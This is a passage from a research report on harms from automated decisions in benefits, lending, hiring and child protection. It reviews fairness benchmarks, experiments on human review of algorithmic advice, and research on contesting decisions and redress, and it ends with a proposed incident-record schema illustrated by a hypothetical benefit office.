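Two of the four datasets appear in both benchmarks: Adult, a set of US census records from 1994, and records of 5,000 to 6,000 defendants whom the COMPAS program scored. Ghai and colleagues also used records of 1,000 German borrowers and data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign.

These datasets are convenient, but some have little to do with decisions about people. In the census data, the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Nobody's application depended on the answer, so researchers cannot follow what happened to people who were wrongly refused. In the marketing data, the "favourable" outcome is a customer buying a savings product.

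Both benchmarks also test each model on records from the same source as its training data. A live system is subject to distribution shift, and the staff who use it may ignore its scores, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold in a benefit office. The finding that a method can close a gap by making a group worse off applies to any system, because it follows from how the measures work.

Lenders could provide better evidence, since US fair-lending law has led them to run fairness programmes for decades. Black and Bogen (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in such programmes and found that firms differ widely in how they test for discrimination and search for less discriminatory models. Firms did the compliance work mainly because regulators examined them. The interviews can't show how much discrimination the programmes prevented, but they suggest that a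 method's benchmark score matters less than whether anyone makes the lender use it.

### What an experiment on human review compares

Human review can look successful or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Suppose officials decide 70 of 100 cases correctly on their own, an algorithm decides 80 correctly, and officials who see its advice decide 76 correctly. The advice helped the officials, but they still made more mistakes than the algorithm would have made alone. An agency that wants to support its staff needs to compare officials with and without the advice, while a legislator who requires human review as a safeguard against the algorithm needs to compare the advised officials with the algorithm alone.

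*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of more than 100 experiments that used the second, stricter kind of comparison. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, though they did better in creative tasks and worse in decision tasks. Working together tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. If that pattern holds in public offices, a reviewer adds most when she has relevant information that the model lacks, and she adds less as the model becomes more accurate.

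Reviewers may defer to automated advice and check less carefully (*automation bias*), or reject it even when it is good (*algorithm aversion*). They may also follow it when it agrees with what they already think (*selective adherence*).

#### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory model (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

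The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

| Advice | Professionals | How the model worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | No model |
| "Fair" model | 474 | Ignored gender and nationality |
| "Generic" model | 477 | Used both; strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans |

Professionals with the generic model received an explicit warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning made no apparent difference, because they followed the model's advice as often as those with the fair model did. Neither group followed the advice much, and even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

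The advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals without a model favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Professionals who had said they preferred a certain gender or nationality chose it more often. Gaudeul and colleagues rightly conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, but this bias was just as strong with the other model or with none.

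In its summary of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported. The second needs qualifying, because the generic model acting alone would have applied its preference for men to every pair. Reviewers who departed from its advice nearly half the time almost certainly weakened that preference. Their performance suffered, however, since most would have earned more by following either model every time.

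The task also gave reviewers little chance to show what they could add. A recruiter normally reads a CV or talks to the applicant, but these professionals saw only a few characteristics and a score for an interview they had not conducted. In follow-up sessions with 13 of them, participants asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

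#### Police officers and their own judgment

Selective adherence appears more clearly in an experiment with Dutch police officers. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

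Officers who use their own judgment can reject bad advice, but they can also reject advice that would have corrected a prejudice. Suppose a caseworker at the benefit office expects migrants to cheat. She might accept a wrong flag on a migrant's claim and dismiss a correct flag on someone else's. If she overrides 20% of all flags, her manager may conclude that she reviews them carefully. To find the problem, the manager would have to compare her overrides by group and check a sample of her decisions against the facts.

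Even then, people may disagree about what counts as a correction. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of someone who oversees a hiring system under the EU's AI Act. The system's provider may have set a statistical standard of fairness, but the overseer has to protect applicants' fundamental rights. EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, so a decision that meets the provider's standard could still be unlawful. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard before they can count a reviewer's mistakes.

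### Green's critique of oversight requirements

Many laws assume that human review works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and the manuals of two disputed risk-assessment tools. He found three approaches, each with its own weakness:

| Approach | Green's objection |
|---|---|
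| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | An agency can avoid the rule by having someone approve each decision without thinking |
| Let officials depart from the advice | People are bad at judging which advice is wrong, so their changes often make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" oversight | No policy defines it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more |

His examples come from real agencies as well as laboratories. London police officers who used live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode risk scores and detained defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. They also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

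Green's second argument is that oversight rules make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and then leave a junior official to take the blame when it fails. He thinks that if an agency trusts a tool so little that staff must keep overriding it, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it.

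The first part of this critique has held up well. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could override the advice and knew when it was discriminatory, but they still didn't prevent the discrimination. However, much of Green's evidence shows that people are unreliable judges of algorithms, and unreliable judges can still catch errors. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes.

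His proposal also needs an exception for small, closely monitored trials. An agency often can't get good evidence about how its own staff and algorithm work together without trying them together, so a strict ban on use before approval would prevent the trial that could justify approval.

### When review and advice have helped

The strongest favourable results come from two randomised trials in American child protection. Both tested whether an algorithm helps professionals, so they don't show how well professionals protect people from an algorithm.

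In a trial covering 4,681 cases, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) randomly gave some workers access to an algorithm when they decided which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. There were 29% fewer hospital admissions for child injuries when workers had the algorithm than when they decided without it. Such admissions are probably rare, so the 29% may represent a small number of children. Child protection services also investigated or monitored Black children less when workers had the algorithm.

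The workers' behaviour suggests that the tool helped by drawing their attention to other information in the case, which they became better at examining. The benefit therefore depended partly on the workers having files they could read and time to read them.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, describes the other trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. The county later received fewer new reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, although a trial of this size could miss a small increase.

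Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, provide evidence on the second comparison. Since 2023 they have received a list of candidates from a recommendation model, which they can use or skip before searching for others themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so 1 means equal rates:

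| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The model alone (its top candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the model's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to use the model, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. For the vacancies where they used it, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710. The overall ratio was 0.699, so the ratio for the skipped vacancies must have been about 0.68. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose any candidates, and the gap that the researchers attribute to combining people and AI is only 0.041.

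A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. The candidates recruiters contacted from the model's list had a ratio of 0.791, against 0.710 if they had contacted the model's top candidates. Here recruiters do seem to have corrected part of the model's bias, without seeing names, photos or gender, which Jobindex hides. The model may have learned its bias from earlier choices, when recruiters could still see names and photos.

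The measure compares contacted candidates with everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they were qualified, so for some vacancies the right ratio could be above or below 1.

These results suggest that review is more likely to help when reviewers have relevant information that the model lacks and enough time to use it. A caseworker who can phone the claimant and ask about the two income figures can get such information, but one who sees only a score of 82 can't. The Michigan staff who averaged wages in the same way as the computer also lacked it, so they had no independent way to notice its mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises research indicating that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance on advice, while having to answer to others reduces automation bias.

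No experiment described here varied these conditions one at a time in a benefit office. Professional staff and a well-liked tool are not enough, since the Colorado trial of drafted questions had both and the tool made no difference to quality or speed.

### Whether anyone followed the decision subject

The experiments measure quite different kinds of success, and few of them measure how the decision subject fared later.

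| Experiment | Main outcome | Later effect on the people concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Ghai and colleagues | Accuracy and gaps between groups | None to measure; public datasets |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | Accuracy and gaps between groups | None to measure; public datasets |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Choices between applicants | Small payments within the experiment |
| Selten and colleagues | Trust in advice and use of it | None to measure; mock system |
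| Kaya and Bogers | Gender balance of contacted candidates | Some candidates replied; hires unknown |
| Baron and colleagues | Placements, services and new reports | New reports of maltreatment |
| Grimon and Mills | Harm to children | Hospital admissions |

The choice of outcome can reverse a conclusion. If the Northampton trial had measured only agreement between supervisors and scores, it could not have shown whether children were safer. New reports are better evidence but still imperfect, because a child in foster care may meet different people who might report a problem. Hospital admissions measure injury more directly. A full assessment would also follow the parents, because an unnecessary investigation or removal seriously harms them.

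Both trials that followed people afterwards concern child protection. For the benefit office, the equivalent outcomes would be weeks without money, rent arrears, evictions and the time a claimant needs to recover what the office owes her. An office could find some of these in its own payment records and would have to ask claimants about the rest.

### Mitigations that these experiments leave out

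None of these experiments varied appeal procedures, notice, procurement rules, staged rollout or withdrawal, so they can't be used to rank model changes and human review against those measures. Other research may have tested some of them. Trials of official letters or appeal deadlines, for example, may belong to research on public administration or welfare law and never mention an algorithm.

Most of these mitigations could be tested. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from managers or from an algorithm, and separately gave some cases a suggested completion date. The algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, while the suggested dates raised it by about 4. The trial shows that an agency can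 randomise something as simple as a deadline, but because it concerned staff workloads, it doesn't show how such changes affect decision subjects.

The benefit office could do something similar:

| Mitigation | What the office could vary at random | What it should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The usual letter, or the letter plus a phone call before payment stops | Honest claimants who keep their payments |
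| Appeals | Whether payment continues during an appeal | Rent arrears, and money the office later fails to recover |
| Staged rollout | The order in which branches start to use the system | Wrongly stopped payments per 1,000 honest claims |
| Withdrawal | The order in which branches switch the system off | The same rate, including mistakes by the staff who take over |
| Procurement rules | Which agencies require suppliers to share error data and pay for faults | How many faults suppliers find and repair |

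Procurement would be the hardest to test, because an agency buys such a system only every few years and a country may have few agencies to compare. Officials can't test withdrawal by keeping a system running in half the branches if they already know it is unlawful. In a trial of notice, every claimant must receive at least the notice the law requires, so the trial can only test improvements on that minimum.

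A trial of phone calls would need few changes to the office's routine. Before stopping payment, staff would phone the claimants for a random half of the 6,500 claims that the system flags. Each half would include about 2,450 honest claimants. If the calls cleared 60% of the honest claimants in the phoned half, 1,470 people would keep their payments. The office would then investigate claims in both halves in the same way to find out how many fraudulent claimants the calls had also cleared. Six months later, it would check which claimants had fallen behind on the rent.

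## Conceptual and interview research on contesting decisions and repairing harm

A phone call before payment stops is a form of prevention, so it comes too late for claimants the office has already cut off. Wong and Rieder (2025) argue in *After Harm* that scholars and lawmakers have paid too little attention to such people. The main guidelines on AI ethics and risk mention redress but give almost no detail. This is consistent with the policy scan in which only 2% of mitigations concerned user rights and recourse.

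Wong and Rieder object to this emphasis for two reasons. First, safeguards sometimes fail, especially in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Second, the usual procedure, in which someone reports a mistake and the organisation traces it, corrects it and perhaps pays compensation, assumes that every harm is easy to describe and ends with payment.

Their criticism applies better to rules written for AI than to law in general. Tort law, which decides when one party is legally responsible for injuring another, is largely about people who have already been harmed, and so is the general law on welfare appeals.

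### Why reversing a decision may not be enough

Wong and Rieder's main example comes from *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Ehsan and colleagues' case study of students in Bangladesh who took British exams. The students' grades improved after the exam boards withdrew the 2020 grading algorithm, but they still felt deeply wronged. Many had blamed their teachers for the low grades and later apologised to them. The teachers stayed angry with the exam boards, which they felt had used them as human shields.

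Better grades could not repair those relationships, so Wong and Rieder call for *moral repair*, an idea from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker. Walker lists six tasks: placing responsibility, acknowledging the wrong, reaffirming the standards it broke, rebuilding trust, restoring hope that others will keep to those standards, and reconnecting the people involved where possible. The exam boards could have accepted responsibility, apologised to students and teachers, met with them, and promised not to repeat the mistake.

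The Bangladesh case shows that harm can outlast a corrected decision, but not that an apology would have removed the harm. Wong and Rieder don't compare people who received an apology with people who didn't. They want both an apology and compensation, but an apology is much cheaper, so an office might be tempted to offer only that.

They also propose that the wider community take on moral repair when nobody can tell which developer or official was responsible. That would give victims some acknowledgement, but it could let the organisations involved off too lightly. Community repair is rarely needed when a benefit office made the decision, because the office can apologise for it regardless of who wrote the software.

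### Recourse, repair, reparation and prevention

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort responses to harm into four kinds. They use "recourse" for anything that stops a harm from continuing, whether the responsible party or the injured one does it, which is a much broader meaning than most researchers on automated decisions give the word. They also count prevention as a form of redress, whereas this report uses "redress" only for what happens after the harm.

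| Their term | What it does | In the benefit office | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stops the harm | The office restarts a claimant's payments | Mitigation |
| Repair | Returns the person to their earlier position | It pays the money she missed | Redress |
| Reparation | Compensates for the harm | It pays for her late fees and distress | Redress |
| Prevention | Stops the harm before it occurs | A caseworker checks flags before payments stop | Mitigation |

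The distinctions are useful because an office can do one of these things without the others.

Hopkins and colleagues argue that all four are harder to obtain when several companies supply parts of a system. A response has to be possible, and the parties have to agree to it or be compelled by someone with the power to do so. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one company's model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model uses patient records that include notes transcribed by another company's speech software. An update makes that software worse at recognizing medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents, and the sepsis model starts to miss high-risk patients.

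The hospital could stop using the sepsis model, but a replacement that reads the same notes might fail the same way. Only the speech company can fix its software, and it may not know that the sepsis model exists. An injured patient who wants compensation has to work out which company caused the error. To prevent a repeat, the companies would have to warn each other about updates and share information they may prefer to keep secret.

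A single company that owned every part could find and fix the fault more easily. But it could also hide the cause, blame the hospital, and refuse to let the hospital drop one product from the bundle. With many small suppliers, the hospital could switch suppliers more freely but would have more trouble tracing the fault. The example illustrates these obstacles but doesn't show how often they occur.

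Companies use the division of work as a defence. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated against job applicants. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected that argument, but applicants first had to fight over whom they could sue.

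### Recourse and contestability in a lending decision

Finding recourse in the usual, narrower sense, a change that gets a better decision next time, is an optimisation problem. If x is a person's current set of features, x′ is a changed set and f is the model, the task is to

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve and x′ being feasible for this person.

Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows and approves them at 6 or above:

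score = 2 × income in tens of thousands − 3 × missed payments

An applicant earns 40,000 and has one missed payment on her record, so she scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5, and the lender refuses her.

| | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her record now | 40,000 | 1 | 5 | Refuse |
| After recourse | 45,000 | 1 | 6 | Approve |
| After a successful challenge to a wrong record | 40,000 | 0 | 8 | Approve |

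If she really missed the payment, she can't undo it, so the feasible change is to earn 5,000 more. But if the missed payment is a recording error, that is bad advice, because with a clean record she would have qualified on 30,000 rather than the 45,000 the lender is telling her to earn. Following the advice would also leave the error on her record.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse concerns only the next decision and so assumes the last one was sound, which lets the lender and the applicant cooperate. An applicant who challenges a refusal, however, suspects it was wrong, and the lender may have reasons to hide the mistake.

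Even good recourse advice can fail if changing one feature affects another. If the applicant took a second job, paid for childcare in advance and missed another payment as a result, her score would fall to 2 × 4.5 − 3 × 2 = 3. Researchers have therefore moved from seeking the nearest set of features that the model would accept to seeking the least demanding action, taking into account its effects on other features. Formal work on contestability is much less developed.

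### Why an explanation may not support a challenge

Two papers from 2026 question the common assumption that explanations enable people to contest decisions. Huang and Grote consider counterfactual explanations, such as "the lender would have approved you if you had earned 5,000 more." That statement can be true even if the applicant's record wrongly lists a missed payment, but it gives her no reason to suspect the error. An explanation that mentioned the missed payment would reveal it. An algorithm usually picks the explanation that involves the smallest change to the applicant's data. Because the lender decides how to measure the size of a change, the lender could choose explanations that conceal its mistakes.

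The features that matter for a challenge are also often different from those that matter for recourse. Nobody can act on advice to change their race, but if a change of race would have reversed the decision, that is strong evidence of discrimination. The test must also cover combinations of features, because a model might refuse a Black woman and accept her only if both her race and her sex were different. With ten features that the lender must not use, testing changes to each one alone and in every combination takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests, even if each feature has only two values.

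Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue more generally that even when a person's intuition is correct, a conflict between it and an explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. That looks absurd and may well reveal a fault in the model, but the model could be wrong about larger loans and still right about the loan she requested. The researchers prove similar results for three popular kinds of explanation.

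They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing the decision itself. The simplest is an incorrect feature value, such as the wrongly recorded missed payment. To use it, the applicant needs to see the data the lender holds about her and find out what the model would decide with the correct data.

Another is evidence that the model did not consider. The applicant may really have missed the payment, but only because her employer paid her late, and she may have cleared the debt three days later. The lender's two features record neither fact. She would have to explain them to a person and persuade them that they change her chance of repaying, which puts the burden on her.

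The third is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models give different results for the same person. Suppose the lender could have trained ten such models, and six would refuse her while four would approve her. Approval and refusal can't both be correct, so at least four of the models must be wrong about what her data justify, but those four could be the ones that approve her. Multiplicity is therefore a good reason for a human to review the refusal, but on its own a weak reason to reverse it.

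Much of the disagreement about explanations comes from different views of what a challenge to a decision has to achieve. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning the decision. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. The odd result about larger loans doesn't justify overturning a decision, but it might justify a review.

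Huang and Grote therefore want to improve explanations rather than give up on them. They would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to look for. Our applicant could ask what would happen with no missed payments, see a score of 8, and realise that her record must contain an error. The limit on questions protects the model and other people's data, but it also makes applicants less likely to discover something useful. For recording errors, a simpler solution, they think, is to ask every applicant to confirm that their record is correct.

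### Evidence from 168 legal cases

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) tested whether successful challenges were more closely associated with access to evidence or with the quality of an explanation. It covers 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 about employment, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. The table shows the 120 cases that had ended.

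| Access to evidence | Successful | Unsuccessful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: data, results, and either the system's logic or comparable cases | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial: results or overall patterns only | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

All six failures with full access concerned online platforms that US law shields from liability for what their users post. Claimants therefore need both evidence and a claim that the law recognises.

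Explanations made almost no difference to whether claimants succeeded. Among claimants with evidence, 94% succeeded with a detailed explanation, 92% with a partial one and 94% with none. All four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These figures don't prove that having evidence helps claimants win. Lawyers may turn down clients who have no evidence, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, such as that it penalised people over 50. A strong case could therefore be counted as having access partly because it was strong.

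The comparison also depends on very few cases without evidence. The main analysis includes 11 that had ended, and the analysis of explanations includes 13. Another 17 were still open. Stewart coded everything alone. His labels for access matched in 47 of the 50 cases he recoded two weeks later, which shows that he was consistent but not that another researcher would agree. Government agencies obtained evidence in all of their cases that had ended, so access partly reflects who brought the case.

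Stewart makes a different argument for *evidentiary rights*, his proposal that people should be able to check the data behind a decision, compare their treatment with that of similar people and test whether changes would alter the result. He thinks fairness requires these rights even if they don't help more claims succeed, because a claim should fail only on its merits, not because the claimant couldn't see the evidence.

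Under his scheme, a rejected job applicant could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to a copy of the model used to reject her. In his example, a 58-year-old woman scores 0.42 when the employer requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference to an independent reviewer, but she would not automatically get an interview.

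The benefit office's claimants would have less freedom, because Stewart would let only licensed representatives run tests on fraud-detection systems. He worries that open access would help people evade them. No agency appears to have tried the full scheme, and his cost estimates come from credit-report disputes and data requests.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to contest decisions that machines make alone. Freiesleben and colleagues think this arguably includes the right to test a model and submit new facts. Stewart disagrees, finding that in practice people get only explanations.

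Stewart accepts that explanations have legitimate uses. An applicant who really missed a payment needs to know what would get her approved next time. A good explanation can also tell an applicant with a valid complaint which record to check. The problem arises when a lender gives her an explanation instead of letting her check the record.

### What affected people want

These proposals assume that people want to see and question the evidence. Bosri and colleagues gave each of 777 people in the United States one of four hypothetical decisions and asked them to rate how acceptable it would be for a person or an automated system to make it.

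| Decision | A person: acceptable to | An automated system: acceptable to |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

Participants significantly preferred a person in every case except insurance. Many explained that a person can consider circumstances missing from the data. That reason is much the same as the demand that a decision-maker consider evidence the model left out. One participant pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may lack a long credit history without being bad borrowers. Participants also worried about human prejudice and moods, and many valued automated systems for their speed and apparent objectivity.

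Their priorities changed with the decision. When they had to choose between fairness and keeping secret whose records had trained the model, 76% put fairness first for hiring but only 40% did for mortgages. Between 68% and 80% preferred accuracy to fairness, depending on the decision. This last result may not generalise, because the survey's example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes, and people might have been less tolerant of one that favoured white applicants.

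In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI training what would make a credit-rating model fair. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first answered in their own words, then used a prototype and a researcher's help to turn their ideas into measurable tests.

One participant wanted to know how often the model correctly recognised good borrowers among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. A standard comparison of men with women, or of foreign workers with everyone else, would miss that group. Participants also made rules for the decision process, such as which features the model could use. The researchers had shown participants eight standard measures before asking them to build their own, which may have influenced the results.

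Neither study provides much evidence about people harmed by a real decision. Bosri and colleagues did not know which participants had faced such decisions. In the credit study, 12 participants had received a loan, five had no experience of loans and one did not say, so perhaps none had been refused one. The students and teachers in Bangladesh, by contrast, had lived through a real decision and could report experience that someone imagining a mortgage application does not have.

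### The limits of individual challenge

Critics object that individual challenges leave unjust systems in place and place the heaviest burden on people with the least time and money. At the benefit office, if 10% of the 4,900 claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, 392 people would get their payments back and 4,508 would not.

The office could reach many of the others by treating each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. If half of the 4,900 stopped payments came from the same confusion between income before and after tax, the office could reopen 2,450 cases after a few appeals, without those claimants having to do anything.

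But an appeal about errors can't correct an unfair rule that the office or lender has applied accurately. The lender in the example treats one missed payment as equal to 15,000 of annual income. That might be especially hard on people whose wages arrive irregularly, even if every record is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately consider only decisions that are mistaken by the decision-maker's own standards, so their framework can't help an applicant who rejects those standards. Stewart also concedes that evidentiary rights would not address systemic harm.

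He also acknowledges the burden on individuals, who would have to guess which features to test and understand the results. He proposes that standard tests run automatically on request, with a plain-language report and publicly funded help for complex cases. Even so, he expects that professionals may have to do much of the work, as trained testers do in US housing discrimination cases. Case workers, as Huang and Grote suggest, would similarly reduce the burden, but they would need funding.

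Collective challenges can go further. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which affected people, campaigners, workers or regulators made demands of the organisations responsible for AI systems. These organisations often denied responsibility or harm, defended the technology, limited who could challenge them, kept information secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. Arkansas, for example, compensated a few people but resisted an audit of its home-care algorithm.

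In the Idaho dispute over care budgets, officials called the formula a trade secret, so residents argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. The state had still not fully replaced the formula by 2026, nine years after the settlement. The British exam boards backed down within the same year, because the harm was obvious and they had an alternative ready. Pi and colleagues selected well-documented disputes, so their study probably misses failures that drew less attention.

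They recommend pooling resources through class actions, shared records of harm and ready-made complaint forms. These still depend on individuals who can show what happened to them. If claimants can't see their own records, lawyers and campaigners will also struggle to find a pattern. People should therefore still have access to the evidence, even though the objection is a good reason not to rely on individual challenges alone.

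It is also a reason to move the work to the organisation wherever possible. The lender could have shown the applicant her record before scoring it and asked whether it was right. She would probably have noticed that it wrongly listed a missed payment, and she wouldn't have needed a lawyer or 50 test applications to prove the error.

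## What a shared classification must record and whether it can be applied

A lender that asks applicants to confirm their records fixes one step in one of the ways automated decisions cause harm. Other lenders and benefit offices can learn from this only if someone records what went wrong, what the lender changed and how many people the change helped. Existing taxonomies and incident databases each record only part of this information.

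Two recent proposals come closest to a shared classification. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares the fields of the AIID and AIAAIC databases and draws up a common schema. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents AIRO, an *ontology*, or machine-readable set of concepts with defined links between them. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, lists terms for AIRO's concepts.

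### Eleven fields and the mistakes they prevent

The table lists the fields that a common record needs. "Proposed here" marks those that the existing schemes lack or cover only in part.

| Field | Mistake if it is missing | Where it exists already |
|---|---|---|
| System and decision type | Readers can't tell advice from a fully automated decision | AIAAIC (sector, purpose, technology); AIRO and VAIR |
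| Who is harmed | Claimants disappear behind the "user", who is a caseworker | AIID; AIRO, which separates users from subjects |
| Harm type | The record names a hazard, such as unequal performance, and omits the lost money | Most harm taxonomies |
| Harm mechanism | Engineers retrain a model when the fault lies in a payment rule or a letter | Causes in Agarwal and Nene's schema; risk sources in AIRO. The full chain of steps: proposed here |
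| Stage of origin | An office adjusts thresholds although it chose the wrong target at the start | AI Risk Repository (before or after deployment); VAIR (ten phases) |
| Severity and reversibility | A payment two days late counts the same as an eviction | Severity in Agarwal and Nene's schema; reversibility in HARM66+, for whole categories. Both for each case: proposed here |
| Exposure | A system that screens more claims looks more dangerous even if each claimant's risk has fallen | Mengesha and colleagues estimate it outside the databases. As a field: proposed here |
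| Mitigation | Another office buys a remedy that has already failed | AIRO (risk controls); separate taxonomies of mitigations |
| Responsible actor | Nobody knows who can repair the fault or who should pay | AIID, AIAAIC and AIRO (developers and deployers) |
| Timing of the mitigation | A long list of safeguards conceals that nobody repays victims | AIRO, by implication. As a field: proposed here |
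| Strength of evidence | A newspaper allegation counts the same as a court's finding | AIID labels its entries "alleged" but does not grade them. Grades: proposed here |

Agarwal and Nene found that neither database had a field for severity or cause. This applies to the databases' basic fields, but Golpayegani and colleagues mention that researchers have also annotated AIID incidents with technical causes under a separate taxonomy. Agarwal and Nene's own schema adds fields for severity and cause but has none for mitigation, exposure or strength of evidence. If a benefit office wrongly stopped 4,900 payments, the schema could record the error and its cause, but not that staff later corrected half of them.

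Mitigation and timing need separate fields because the same action can come before or after the harm. For example, a caseworker can prevent a loss by checking a flag before payments stop, but the same check a month later can only repair the loss.

The responsible actor may be more than one organisation, and recording a single name would hide how responsibility is divided. In the sepsis example, only the speech company could fix the fault, but a court might make the hospital pay.

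A shared classification should grade the strength of evidence separately for each entry about a case, because the evidence is often much stronger for some parts of a case than for others. In the Dutch childcare affair, parliament established that officials had treated parents unjustly, but the number of real victims is still in dispute. A single grade for the whole affair would understate the evidence of injustice or overstate the evidence for the number of victims.

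### The benefit office's record

Here is the record for the benefit office, on the assumption that staff look again at every payment the system has stopped.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and decision type | Fraud model with a payment rule; stops payments without a person's approval |
| Who is harmed | 4,900 honest claimants, of whom 2,548 are migrants |
| Harm type | Allocative: lost income. Later effects, such as rent arrears, not yet counted |
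| Harm mechanism | Two forms ask for income before and after tax; the matching program reads the difference as concealment; the score crosses the threshold; payment stops; the letter goes to an old address |
| Stage of origin | Design of the forms and the matching program; the payment rule lets the error through |
| Severity and reversibility | From four weeks to a year without payment. The office can repay the money but can't easily undo an eviction |
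| Exposure | 98,000 honest claims screened, 5% wrongly stopped |
| Mitigation | Staff review, then appeals |
| Responsible actor | The supplier can repair the program; the office can change the payment rule and owes the money |
| Timing of the mitigation | After the harm |
| Strength of evidence | Number of wrongful stops: investigation of a random sample. Mechanism: files of one claimant, so its share of the errors is unknown |

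The last entry matters because a plausible story about one claimant can easily become the accepted explanation for all 4,900.

Suppose the staff review corrects half of the wrongful stops, which leaves 2,450 people without their payments. If one in ten of them appeals and all the appeals succeed, 245 more get their money back and 2,205 do not:

people still cut off = wrongful stops × (1 − share corrected by staff) × (1 − share who appeal × share who win)

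4,900 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1 × 1) = 2,205

The appeals in this example have a perfect success rate, yet they help only 5% of the people whom the office wrongly cut off.

The office could instead review each flag before stopping payment. To compare the two arrangements, suppose a review takes four weeks, an appeal succeeds 20 weeks after payment stops, and everyone else goes unpaid for the rest of the year after the flag.

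| | Review after payment stops | Review before payment stops |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants who lose any payments | 4,900 | 2,450 |
| Cleared by staff | 2,450 | 2,450 |
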